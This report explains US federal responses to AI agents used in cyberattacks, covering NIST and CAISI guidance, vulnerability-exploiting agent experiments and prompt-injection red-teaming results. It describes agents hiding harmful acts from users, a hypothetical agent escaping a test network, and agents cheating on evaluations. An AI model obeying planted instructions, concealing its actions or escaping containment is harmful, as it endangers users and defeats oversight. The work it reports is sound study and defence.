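# How US policymakers and NIST respond to the malicious use of AI agents in cyberattacks

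## AI agents, cyber misuse and the federal bodies involved

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it use tools and take a series of actions toward a goal. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) stress in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent can plan and adjust over many steps with only occasional human supervision. Companies use agents to write software and handle routine business. The same abilities let an agent find a vulnerability (a software flaw that an attacker can abuse), write an exploit (the code or steps that abuse it) and carry out much of a break-in with little human help.

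The US federal government has responded with technical guidance, tests of AI models, presidential orders, criminal law and bills in Congress. Much of this is voluntary for AI companies. The government has largely trusted the industry to police itself, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Responsibility is spread over many agencies, and the government changed its official term for the technology in autumn 2026, which makes the official documents harder to follow.

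### How an agent carries out an attack

A language model on its own only produces text. A program turns it into an agent by giving it a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a network scanner, and then running a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. The loop continues until the model writes that it has reached the goal, or until the time or money runs out.

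Intrusions suit this loop because they consist of small steps, each depending on the result of the one before. During reconnaissance, the agent collects public information about the target and lists the machines reachable from the internet and the software they run. To get in, it looks for known vulnerabilities in that software or tries passwords leaked from elsewhere until something works. The first machine it enters is seldom the one the attacker wants, so the agent searches it for stored passwords and keys and uses them to log in to others, which security specialists call lateral movement. It then finds the valuable files, sorts them and copies them out.

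Hackers have automated parts of cyberattacks for decades. An ordinary script stops when something happens that its author did not foresee, but an agent can process an unfamiliar error message and try another approach. One person can also run many agents at once. Companies pay testers to attack their own networks using the same steps as criminals, so whether a command is legal can depend on who gives it, and the model often has no sure way to tell whether a user is authorized.

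### Misuse, hijacking and uninstructed action

Federal documents often run together three problems that need different remedies.

Malicious use, or misuse, means that a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm, for example by telling an agent to break into a hospital's computer systems and copy patient records. Criminal law can punish that person because the harm was intended. Tests before release can show how much the model would help an attacker, and the developer can train it to refuse, watch for suspicious requests and close the attacker's account. Most of these safeguards fail with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because the developer cannot see what people do with it. The remaining defense is to repair vulnerabilities before attackers' agents exploit them.

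In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in data an agent reads to make it act against its user. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarize the morning's emails, and one message contains a hidden instruction to forward the payroll file to an outside address. Training the model to refuse criminal requests helps little, because forwarding a file is an ordinary request. The remedy is mostly engineering. The builder limits what the agent can reach, separates outside text from the user's instructions as far as possible, and has a person confirm sensitive steps. NIST, the federal standards agency, has tested how well agents withstand such attacks.

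Uninstructed action is a harmful act that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. For example, an agent practicing on a sealed test network might find a way out and break into a real company's server because the server holds something useful for the exercise. Prosecution is poorly suited to such cases because it usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody intended a crime. More useful responses are containment, monitoring, a quick way to stop the agent, and some duty on the developer to report what happened.

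These categories overlap. Someone who hijacks an agent is also a malicious actor, and prosecutors can pursue them as one. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a harmless case that involved two kinds of problem. The AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost without being asked to, and it also gave steep discounts when employees talked it into them. Better pricing judgment would have prevented the below-cost sales, but to avoid the discounts Claude also needed to resist some customer requests.

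The task list of the government's AI testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), mixes these problems. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISI)* page lists one task of developing guidelines for the security of AI systems, which includes protection against hijacking. Another is to evaluate capabilities that may endanger national security, including cyber capabilities, which mainly concerns misuse. No task specifically covers American models acting without instructions. The closest concerns "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems, although CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations.

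### The federal bodies

| Body | Where it sits | Its part in this subject | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | Commerce Department | Writes standards and guidance; runs the National Vulnerability Database | Very little |
| CAISI | Inside NIST | Tests AI models; makes agreements with their developers | Nothing |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Department of Homeland Security | Helps protect civilian networks and critical infrastructure | Security fixes at civilian federal agencies |
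| National Security Agency (NSA) | Defense Department | Gathers signals intelligence; protects national security systems | Security measures on those systems |
| National Cyber Director | Executive Office of the President | Advises the president on cyber policy and coordinates agencies | Nothing from companies |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | Executive Office of the President | Advises on science and AI policy | Nothing from companies |
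| Justice Department | Cabinet department | Investigates hackers, through the FBI, and prosecutes them | Can bring criminal charges |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Commission outside the cabinet departments | Acts against unfair or deceptive business practices | Can demand documents and sue companies |

The Justice Department is the natural body to handle misuse of AI agents, and NIST is the natural body to handle hijacking. No federal body is as clearly responsible for actions an agent takes without instructions. CAISI can test for such actions, and the FTC could pursue a company that made false promises about its safeguards, but neither body exists mainly to deal with them.

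NIST's *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) lists congressional mandates, executive orders, the needs of industry and the agency's own expertise as drivers of its AI work. In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. The force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI, according to Duster's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). It is to have contact with consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

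Congress divides oversight by agency. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee oversee NIST. The two homeland security committees oversee CISA, and the intelligence and armed services committees oversee the NSA. The two judiciary committees handle changes to the hacking laws, while Senate Commerce and House Energy and Commerce oversee the FTC. A bill covering several of these areas might therefore have to pass through several committees with different interests.

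### Whom each instrument binds

Companies follow NIST's voluntary guidance because customers or insurers expect them to, or because they have signed a contract that requires it.

An executive order is a directive from the president to officials in the executive branch, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*. For example, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, gave a committee of federal officials 30 days to prioritize the defense of national security systems, according to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Such orders affect companies mostly as suppliers to the government. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to keep the government from using AI models with ideological biases, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation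 and Security* (2026). Developers can still sell such models to other customers.

A president can impose requirements directly on companies only where a statute already grants that power. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as any president can do with a predecessor's executive order.

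CISA issues binding operational directives, which apply only to civilian agencies of the executive branch. They do not cover private companies, Congress, the courts, the military or the intelligence agencies. CISA's power to issue them comes from a 2014 federal information security statute. In 2021, it ordered civilian agencies to meet fixed deadlines for repairing vulnerabilities that attackers were already exploiting. A January 2022 presidential memorandum gave the NSA's director a similar power over national security systems.

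Federal statutes bind everyone they cover, and only Congress can pass or amend them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, applies to anyone who breaks into a protected computer. The FTC Act's ban on unfair or deceptive practices applies to most businesses. Both are general laws that Congress wrote long before AI agents existed. Companies do not have to follow the documents that address agents in most detail, such as NIST's guidance.

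### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST. The institute had no regulatory power and got access to unreleased models only through voluntary agreements with companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed such agreements in August 2024. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

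In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, the center's priorities also changed, and it was to serve as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. The center continued to test for national security risks and to rely on voluntary agreements.

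In autumn 2026, the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). This renaming changed less than the previous one. NIST's current list of the center's tasks opens almost exactly as the Commerce Department's 2025 list did, with "SI" in place of "AI".

ABC News reported in November that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and that a director appointed in April left within days. The next director resigned after a few months, leaving the head of NIST as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the center had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. However, NIST lists several documents under the center's new name, including a draft on measuring "uplift", the extra help that an AI system gives a person with a task. The draft is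 open for comment until February 22, 2027.

Control of the center has also been moving toward the White House, though the details come from unnamed officials. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November, ABC News carried an account of a looser arrangement, in which staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

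Critics of the arrangement fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect a center closer to the president to gain standing, and perhaps money. Both could be right. But CAISI cannot order companies to do anything, and much of its outside influence comes from what it publishes. A lasting halt to its reports would probably matter more to outsiders than a change in its place within the government.

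### Executive Order 14434

The center's latest name follows from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the official federal term for artificial intelligence. Trump had tried out the name at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). He then held a poll on his social network, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

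So far, the order changes little beyond the wording of new documents. The law firm Wiley Rein sets out the terms in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). Agencies must use the new term in letters, websites, reports and policy documents as far as the law permits. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording. SI has the same statutory definition as AI. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions to meet objectives set by people. Kratsios had 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition to put before Congress.

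In a federal document, even a spam filter can count as "super intelligence" (SI). This invites misunderstanding, because outside government the term usually means a system far more capable than any human. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* that some experts call the federal term more aspirational than accurate. Even people who have welcomed the term use it differently. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* (2026), Hammond renamed a Washington think tank's AI program to match the federal term, but he reserves "Super Intelligence" for persistent, goal-directed agents that outdo human experts in several respects and keeps spam filters under the older, broader term "AI".

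Wiley Rein also warns that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws and industry standards. NIST already uses both vocabularies. By September 30 it had retitled its main page on the subject *Super intelligence*, but the best-known document listed there is still called the AI Risk Management Framework. Anyone searching federal records from late 2026 onward will need both terms, and both names for CAISI.

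## Early experiments with hacking agents and NIST's guidance on misuse

In 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign published two early experiments in which AI agents broke into copies of real software on their own. That year, NIST also released its first guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful AI models. The experiments and the guidance both addressed the possibility that a model could do much of an attacker's work, but NIST's drafts on misuse do not cite the Illinois experiments.

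### The Illinois experiments

In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 "one-day" vulnerabilities, which are publicly known flaws that a system's owner has not yet repaired. Fourteen came from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) database, a public catalog of such flaws. The other came from academic research on attacks against online shops, and hackers had used a form of it to take $50 million from a cryptocurrency exchange. All 15 affected open-source software, because the team needed to install vulnerable versions in a sealed test environment.

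The agent took only 91 lines of code. It gave a language model access to a web browser, a command line, web search, a file editor and a tool for running programs. The researchers gave it the CVE description of a flaw, let it try five times, and checked by hand whether it had succeeded.

The agent exploited 13 of the 15 flaws at least once when it used OpenAI's GPT-4. With nine other models, eight of them open-weight, it exploited none. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also exploited none, but that comparison means less because the scanners could not run on several of the flaws and do not carry out attacks on their own. One of GPT-4's two failures involved a website that was hard for the agent to navigate. The other flaw had a description in Chinese, which may have confused the agent because its instructions were in English.

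When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 still identified the right vulnerability in five cases, a third of the total, but exploited only one of them. Fang and colleagues concluded that finding a vulnerability was harder than exploiting it, but the descriptions evidently helped GPT-4 exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them.

The agent also tended to choose one type of attack and try variations of it, without going back to consider others. The second experiment, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), addressed this weakness by dividing the work among several agents. A planning agent explored a website and decided what to attack. A manager agent then called on six others, most of them specialists in one kind of attack, such as SQL injection (entering database commands into a web form). The manager used the results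 of earlier attempts to give the next agent better instructions.

The team tested this system on 14 flaws in web software, without descriptions. All of them became public after GPT-4's training data ended.

| Test with GPT-4 | Flaws exploited at least once in five attempts | Share of single attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, with descriptions (15 flaws) | 87% | 40% |
| One agent, without descriptions (15 flaws) | 7% | Not reported |
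| Team of agents, without descriptions (14 flaws) | 42% | 18% |
| One agent, without descriptions (14 flaws) | About 21% | About 4% |

Replacing the specialists with a general hacking agent halved the team's score over five attempts. Removing the planner and calling specialists at random cut it to a sixth of the original. The underlying model was the same each time, so a safety test that uses a simple agent can badly underestimate what a more patient attacker would achieve with the same model.

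Both experiments included a flaw in alf.io, a ticket reservation system. The single agent exploited it when given a description of the flaw. The team of agents, which had no description, failed because the vulnerable address appeared nowhere on the website.

### How far the results reach

The samples were small. The two papers cover only 25 different flaws, four of which appear in both, and in the first study a single flaw changes the success rate by almost seven percentage points. The samples also exclude commercial software whose code is not public. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing open-source web software may have biased their sample, and they leave the problem to future work.

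GPT-4 might have learned about some of the flaws in training, but Fang and colleagues report that 11 of the 15 became public after its training data ended, and that it exploited nine of those 11. They add that many public descriptions omit the steps of an attack. This is a good answer on training data, but the agent could also search the web, where working attack code for known flaws often circulates. Fang and colleagues do not report checking what it looked up. In the second experiment, the researchers made sure the agents did not search for the flaws.

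The second paper's title uses the term "zero-day", which usually means a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. All 14 flaws in the paper already had CVE entries and were new only to the model. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) nevertheless describes them as unpublished and previously unknown. It also gives the first paper's 87% figure without the 7%.

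Outsiders cannot easily repeat either experiment. Fang and colleagues left their prompt out of the public paper but offered it on request, while Zhu and colleagues released neither code nor prompts. Both teams say that OpenAI asked them to withhold this material, and they defend doing so as normal practice for research that criminals could use. But the practice can hinder other researchers. Fang and colleagues themselves could not fully explain why an agent in another 2024 study had performed much worse than theirs, because its developers had not published the details.

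The papers estimate that a successful attack costs $8.80 with the single agent and $24.40 with the team, compared with $25 and $75, respectively, for a human expert. Both sets of figures are rough and leave out much of what a real intrusion involves. The success rates are now mainly of historical interest because current models are far more capable than GPT-4, as CAISI's published tests of Chinese models also show.

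### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's general guidance on AI is older than these experiments. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to develop a voluntary framework, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It applies to any organization that builds or uses AI, whether the system is a bank's credit-scoring program or a frontier model.

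The framework has four functions. Under "govern", an organization writes its rules and decides who is responsible for the risks. Under "map", it works out what a system is for, whom it could affect and what could go wrong. Under "measure", it tests and tracks those risks, and under "manage", it decides which to deal with first and acts on them. Governing continues throughout, and the organization repeats the other three as the system changes.

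For example, a bank that wanted an agent to repair its software would name an executive responsible for the agent (govern) and list the systems the agent can reach (map). It would then test how often the agent makes dangerous changes (measure) and perhaps require a programmer to approve each one (manage). The framework includes no test for hacking ability and sets no limit on it. Its main contribution is a common vocabulary, which NIST has reused in later documents. According to an unsigned online guide, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*, the 2023 version was still in force in April 2026, with a revision pending.

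### The Generative AI Profile

A "profile" applies the framework to one technology or industry. NIST released the final Generative AI Profile, NIST AI 600-1, on July 26, 2024, together with the first draft of its misuse guidance, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024). The profile covers 12 risks and suggests just over 200 actions, sorted under the framework's four functions.

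Information security is one of the 12 risks, and NIST divides it into two parts. First, generative AI can make attacks easier by helping people find vulnerabilities, write malicious software or compose convincing phishing emails. NIST cites reports that language models can already find some vulnerabilities and write code to exploit them. Second, the AI system itself is a new target. An attacker can corrupt its training data, steal the model or hijack it.

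NIST's profile suggests that organizations test whether people can use a system to attack other systems, for example by having it write malicious code, and whether it withstands hidden instructions. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the profile also suggests having procedures for shutting a system down when necessary. However, NIST wrote the profile mainly for systems that produce text, images and other content. An unsigned guide titled *NIST AI 600-1* found no update to the profile and no extension for agents in early 2026.

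### NIST AI 800-1 and the decision to release a model

NIST's most detailed guidance on misuse is NIST AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, published the first draft in 2024 and the second in January 2025. In this guidance, a dual-use foundation model is a large general-purpose model that is good, or could easily become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety. One example is a model that could automatically find and exploit vulnerabilities against many targets. The guidance excludes accidental harm, so it does not address actions that agents take without being instructed to.

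Both drafts have seven objectives. As an example, suppose a company plans to build a model that it expects to be good at finding flaws in web software, and must decide whether and how to release it. The steps below follow the second draft.

The first objective is to identify potential misuse risk. Before training a model, the company predicts what it will be able to do by looking at similar models already in use. It then writes "threat profiles", each describing an attacker, the tasks the attacker has to complete, which of them the model would help with, and the resulting harm. One profile might describe a criminal gang that locks companies' files and demands payment. The company counts only the marginal risk, which is the danger the model adds to what the gang could do with existing tools.

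According to an appendix on cyber misuse, a model can add danger by saving attackers time, making each attack more likely to succeed, or letting less skilled people attempt attacks. The appendix includes a simple calculation for the time saved. If the model takes over a task that uses 20% of a gang's time, each attack takes 80% as long, and the gang can carry out 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If such attacks now cause $400 million of damage a year, the model adds $100 million. This estimate is only a starting point, because the additional targets may be harder to break into, which would lower the figure, or faster attacks may attract more criminals, which would raise it. For a rare disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, a company would multiply the damage by the increase in the disaster's probability.

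Under the second objective, planning, the company matches each ability it expects with safeguards and sets aside the people and time to build them. It also decides in advance what to do if the safeguards prove too weak.

The third objective is to protect the model from unauthorized access, if necessary. A thief who copied the model's parameters could run it without the company's controls. The company therefore estimates whether criminals, foreign governments or its own employees could steal the parameters, and might require two people to approve any access. Theft matters much less if the company intends to publish the parameters.

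Measurement, the fourth objective, begins with tests that need few resources, such as "capture the flag" puzzles, in which an agent has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. A model that fails puzzles experts solve quickly will probably fail at harder attacks on real systems. Success is less informative, because puzzles are smaller than real software and always have a solution. If the model does well, the company tests it on real programs with known flaws or on simulated networks.

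The company should give the agent good tools and instructions, since attackers will do the same. It should also consider how many attempts an attacker would get. The 87% in the first Illinois experiment is more relevant than the 40% to the owner of an unpatched server that an attacker can probe repeatedly. Separately, a "red team" of people acting as attackers tries to get past the model's safeguards.

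The fifth objective is to mitigate the risk before release. The company can train the model to refuse suspicious requests, but according to the appendix, an attacker can pose as a programmer who wants to repair his own code, or split an attack into requests that each look harmless. A more promising step is to give the model first to software makers and security teams whose identity the company has verified, so that they can repair flaws before criminals get access. This helps only partly, because many organizations install repairs slowly and some old systems no longer receive any. The company should also leave a margin of safety, since users will find better ways to use the model after its release.

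The sixth objective covers the period after release, when the company monitors for misuse, closes attackers' accounts and adjusts its safeguards. It also pays outsiders who report weaknesses and promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith. The seventh objective is disclosure. The company publishes its test methods and results as far as is safe, and shares confirmed cases of misuse with other developers and incident databases.

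A cautious company would probably keep the model's parameters private and offer access only through its own servers, to verified defenders first. But NIST's guidance doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, so two companies with identical test results could make opposite decisions and both claim to have followed it.

### What changed between the drafts

| Subject | First draft, July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 |
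|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | The developer sets a level of risk that it considers unacceptable | The developer matches safeguards to expected abilities and considers its own risk tolerance |
| Release | Only where the developer adequately manages misuse risk; otherwise change, delay or cancel it | Change or delay it if the developer cannot adequately manage the risk |
| Last resort | Not developing the model at all | Delaying its development |
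| Disclosure | To independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | To other developers and users of the model, to advance the science of AI safety |
| Cyber misuse | Brief mentions | A separate appendix, with another on chemical and biological misuse |
| Other organizations | Mostly outside the document's focus | Suggested steps for eight groups, including cloud providers and sites that host models |

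The second draft is more useful to people who test models, but developers who follow it commit to less. Under the first draft, the company in the example would have set a limit in advance, perhaps $50 million of added damage a year. The estimate of $100 million would then have ruled out release until safeguards had halved it. Under the second draft, the company could weigh the same estimate against the model's benefits and its own tolerance for risk without setting a limit.

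Some of the changes match commenters' requests. SIIA, a software industry association, objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike and did not account for how poorly misuse risk could be measured. It wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. In the second draft, NIST acknowledges that the state of the science may prevent some objectives from being fully met. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked NIST to address multi-agent systems, in which misuse can spread from one agent to the next. The second draft discusses agents that carry out whole attacks but does not address multi-agent systems separately.

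Open-weight models were the hardest problem for NIST's guidance, because much of the first draft relied on controls that do not work once people have downloaded a model, such as monitoring users and closing accounts. Read strictly, the draft could have discouraged developers from releasing open models at all.

The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, sent NIST a detailed response in September 2024 and says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. NIST did make several changes that help open-weight developers. It added marginal risk to the document's scope, which lets a developer argue that attackers already have equally good tools. It added the words "if necessary" to the objective on unauthorized access. It also moved its explicit warning that publishing a model's parameters limits monitoring and response out of the main recommendations,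 but kept a similar caution in an appendix. The appendix suggests that developers offer a model through their own servers, to learn how people use it, before publishing the parameters.

The marginal-risk argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how capable the existing open-weight models are when a new one is released. In the Illinois experiments, every open-weight model scored zero, so releasing another of similar ability would have added little danger by that measure. The argument is weaker for a model that is clearly better than anything attackers can already download, and no one can recall such a model after release if the risk estimate proves wrong.

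Not all supporters of stronger safety rules saw the revision as a retreat. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the advice for other organizations and said several changes reflected its earlier suggestions.

### The experiments NIST cited, and the guidance since 2025

None of the second draft's 111 endnotes cites either Illinois paper, nor do the notes to the first draft's seven objectives. The AI Risk Management Framework could not have cited them because it came out more than a year before they did.

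NIST did cite other work on hacking agents. The second draft refers to two standard tests made up of capture-the-flag puzzles, Cybench and a collection from New York University. It cites two 2024 studies of agents that solve such puzzles, EnIGMA and *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, to show that a better agent can get better results from the same model. It also cites the security company XBOW's account of how its agent found a way around the login system of Scoold, a real question-and-answer program. To support the value of good tools, it cites Google's Project Naptime, which tested how well language models could find vulnerabilities.

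Some of NIST's advice closely resembles the Illinois work. For example, the cyber appendix suggests adjusting a test's difficulty by changing how much the model is told about a flaw, as Fang and colleagues did. But the idea is obvious and other researchers used it too, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. NIST staff may have read the papers without citing them. The only citation connecting the two is in a later version of the paper by Zhu and colleagues, which cites CAISI's work on agent hijacking as a sign of government interest in the field. Daniel Kang, who led the Illinois research, is also listed as an informal reviewer of the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), which is an international assessment, not a NIST document.

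The second draft lost much of its political backing five days after its release, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that had called for the guidance. The comment period still ran until March 15, 2025, as planned in NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Werner (2024) still called the guide an active initiative in a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models*, but based this on information from August 2025. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, though parts of the work continue in other forms. CAISI's current draft on measuring "uplift" covers a kind of test that the second draft described in an appendix.

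## NIST's tests of agent hijacking and its work on agent standards

Since 2025, most of NIST's work on agents has dealt with hijacking rather than with people who deliberately misuse a model. CAISI has tested how easily an attacker can turn an agent against its user, and NIST has started several projects on agent security. By early December 2026, those projects had produced drafts, blog posts and a summary of public comments, but apparently no finished standard.

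### How a hijacking works

Suppose Maria has an AI agent that can read her email and edit her calendar, and she asks it to summarize the morning's messages. One is a garden shop's newsletter. At the bottom, in white text on a white background, someone has added an instruction for any AI assistant to put "Buy tulips" in the calendar for 3 p.m. and not mention this in its summary.

The program that runs the agent first sends the model a block of text containing the developer's instructions, a list of tools and Maria's request. The model outputs a request to open the inbox. The program fetches the messages, adds their full text to the block, including the sentence planted in white letters, and sends everything back. Maria's request and the planted sentence are now both plain English in one long text. If the model ignores the planted sentence, it just writes the summary. If it follows the sentence,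 it first outputs a request to change the calendar, which the program carries out because Maria gave the agent that permission. The model then writes a normal summary, and Maria later finds an appointment with tulips on her calendar without knowing how it got there.

The attacker only had to send Maria a message, without stealing her password or exploiting a flaw in her email program. A different sentence in it could have made the agent forward her files.

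Older software has had similar problems, such as SQL injection, which programmers prevent by keeping database commands strictly apart from the data that users enter. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this separation is very hard with agents because a language model takes its instructions in ordinary text, so any text it reads can work as a command.

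A filter that removes instructions from incoming messages would help, but it cannot solve the problem because ordinary email is full of instructions. "Please move our meeting to 3 p.m." is useful from a colleague but may be an attack from a stranger, so the filter would have to determine who wrote the message and what Maria wants. Attackers can also reword an instruction until it gets through, write it in another language or hide it in invisible characters.

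Defenses that block nearly every attack may also throw away harmless text. *SecFid*, a comparison of defenses from the University of Illinois, measures both their security and their "fidelity", which is roughly how much harmless outside text still reaches the task. One method, Defensive Tokens, reached about 98% security by suppressing more than half of the harmless content. Across 252 scenarios with tool-using agents, security ranged from 94% to 100%, but fidelity ranged only from 32% to 73%. For example, Maria's assistant might ignore the tulips but also miss her colleague's request to move the meeting.

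### CAISI's first experiments

CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* on January 17, 2025, two days after the second draft of the misuse guidance. Its staff used AgentDojo, an open-source test environment from the university ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. In each scenario, the agent gets a legitimate task and comes across data containing an attack meant to make it do a second, malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

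The agent ran on Anthropic's October 2024 upgrade of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models most resistant to hijacking in AgentDojo's own tests. CAISI's staff spent several days fixing bugs in the environment and adding more dangerous malicious tasks. In one, the agent had to download and run a program from an unknown address, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. In others, it had to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or send a personalized phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent often carried out all three kinds of task. CAISI published its improvements and advised evaluators to keep extending such shared environments.

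The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time in the office setting. CAISI and testers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for this model, using some of the office tasks for practice and the rest for the final test. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time in the final test. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the system an agent works in.

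Both tests used the same model, so the 11% attack success rate showed mainly that the model could resist familiar attacks. A developer's low rate on a public test may show only the same thing. CAISI advises writing new attacks for each new model.

CAISI also warned against relying on averages. Five malicious tasks had an average success rate of 57%, but they ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The attack that made the agent run a malicious program was dangerous and often succeeded. Stealing the files worked much less often, but one success could do far more damage than many harmless emails.

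The staff then tried each of the five attacks 25 times, since a model can respond differently to the same input. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per attempt, for example, an attacker who tries 25 times has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

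| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 25 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 39% |
| 1% | 22% | 63% |
| 5% | 72% | 99% |
| 10% | 93% | Over 99.9% |

With CAISI's average success rate of 57%, the formula would predict almost certain success after 25 attempts, but the measured rate was 80%. The tasks differed too much for one probability to describe them all. If four of five attacks always worked within 25 attempts and the fifth never did, the average would be 80%. Repeating an attack helps only if it sometimes works. Evaluators therefore have to run the repeated attempts on each task rather than calculate the result from an average.

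Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so CAISI's methods matter more today than its exact rates.

### The red-teaming competition

Writing new attacks for every model takes many skilled people, and a public competition with prizes is one way to find them. CAISI joined one as a co-judge in April 2025, according to an announcement by Gray Swan (2025), a company that tests AI systems and sells protection for them. CAISI then worked with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies on a competition devoted to hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which three CAISI employees co-wrote, reports the results.

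Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models from nine developers. The organizers wrote 41 scenarios for agents that called tools such as an email program, agents that wrote code, and agents that operated a computer through its screen. In one scenario, the agent had to check a user's inbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

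An attack counted only if the agent did the harmful act and hid it from the user. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model graded its final answer. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so they could not direct more attacks at a model because of its reputation.

They made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Every model failed at least once. The paper gives these rates for five of them:

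| Model | Developer | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

The other eight models fell between Gemini and Opus, with OpenAI's two GPT-5 models toward the lower end. Participants beat Gemini in all 37 main-round scenarios and Opus in 13.

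These rates understate how often the agents obeyed an attacker, because they leave out hijackings the user could have noticed. Gemini did the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and met the conditions for its final answer in about 53% of those cases, which gives the 8.5% rate. Opus met those conditions in about 24% of the cases where it did the harmful act, so it must have done the act in roughly 2% of attempts.

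More capable models were not reliably safer, so buyers can't rely on capability as a guide to safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a hard science test, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Across all the models, the link between science scores and resistance to attacks was weak and not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that resistance depends more on how a developer trains its models than on their general ability.

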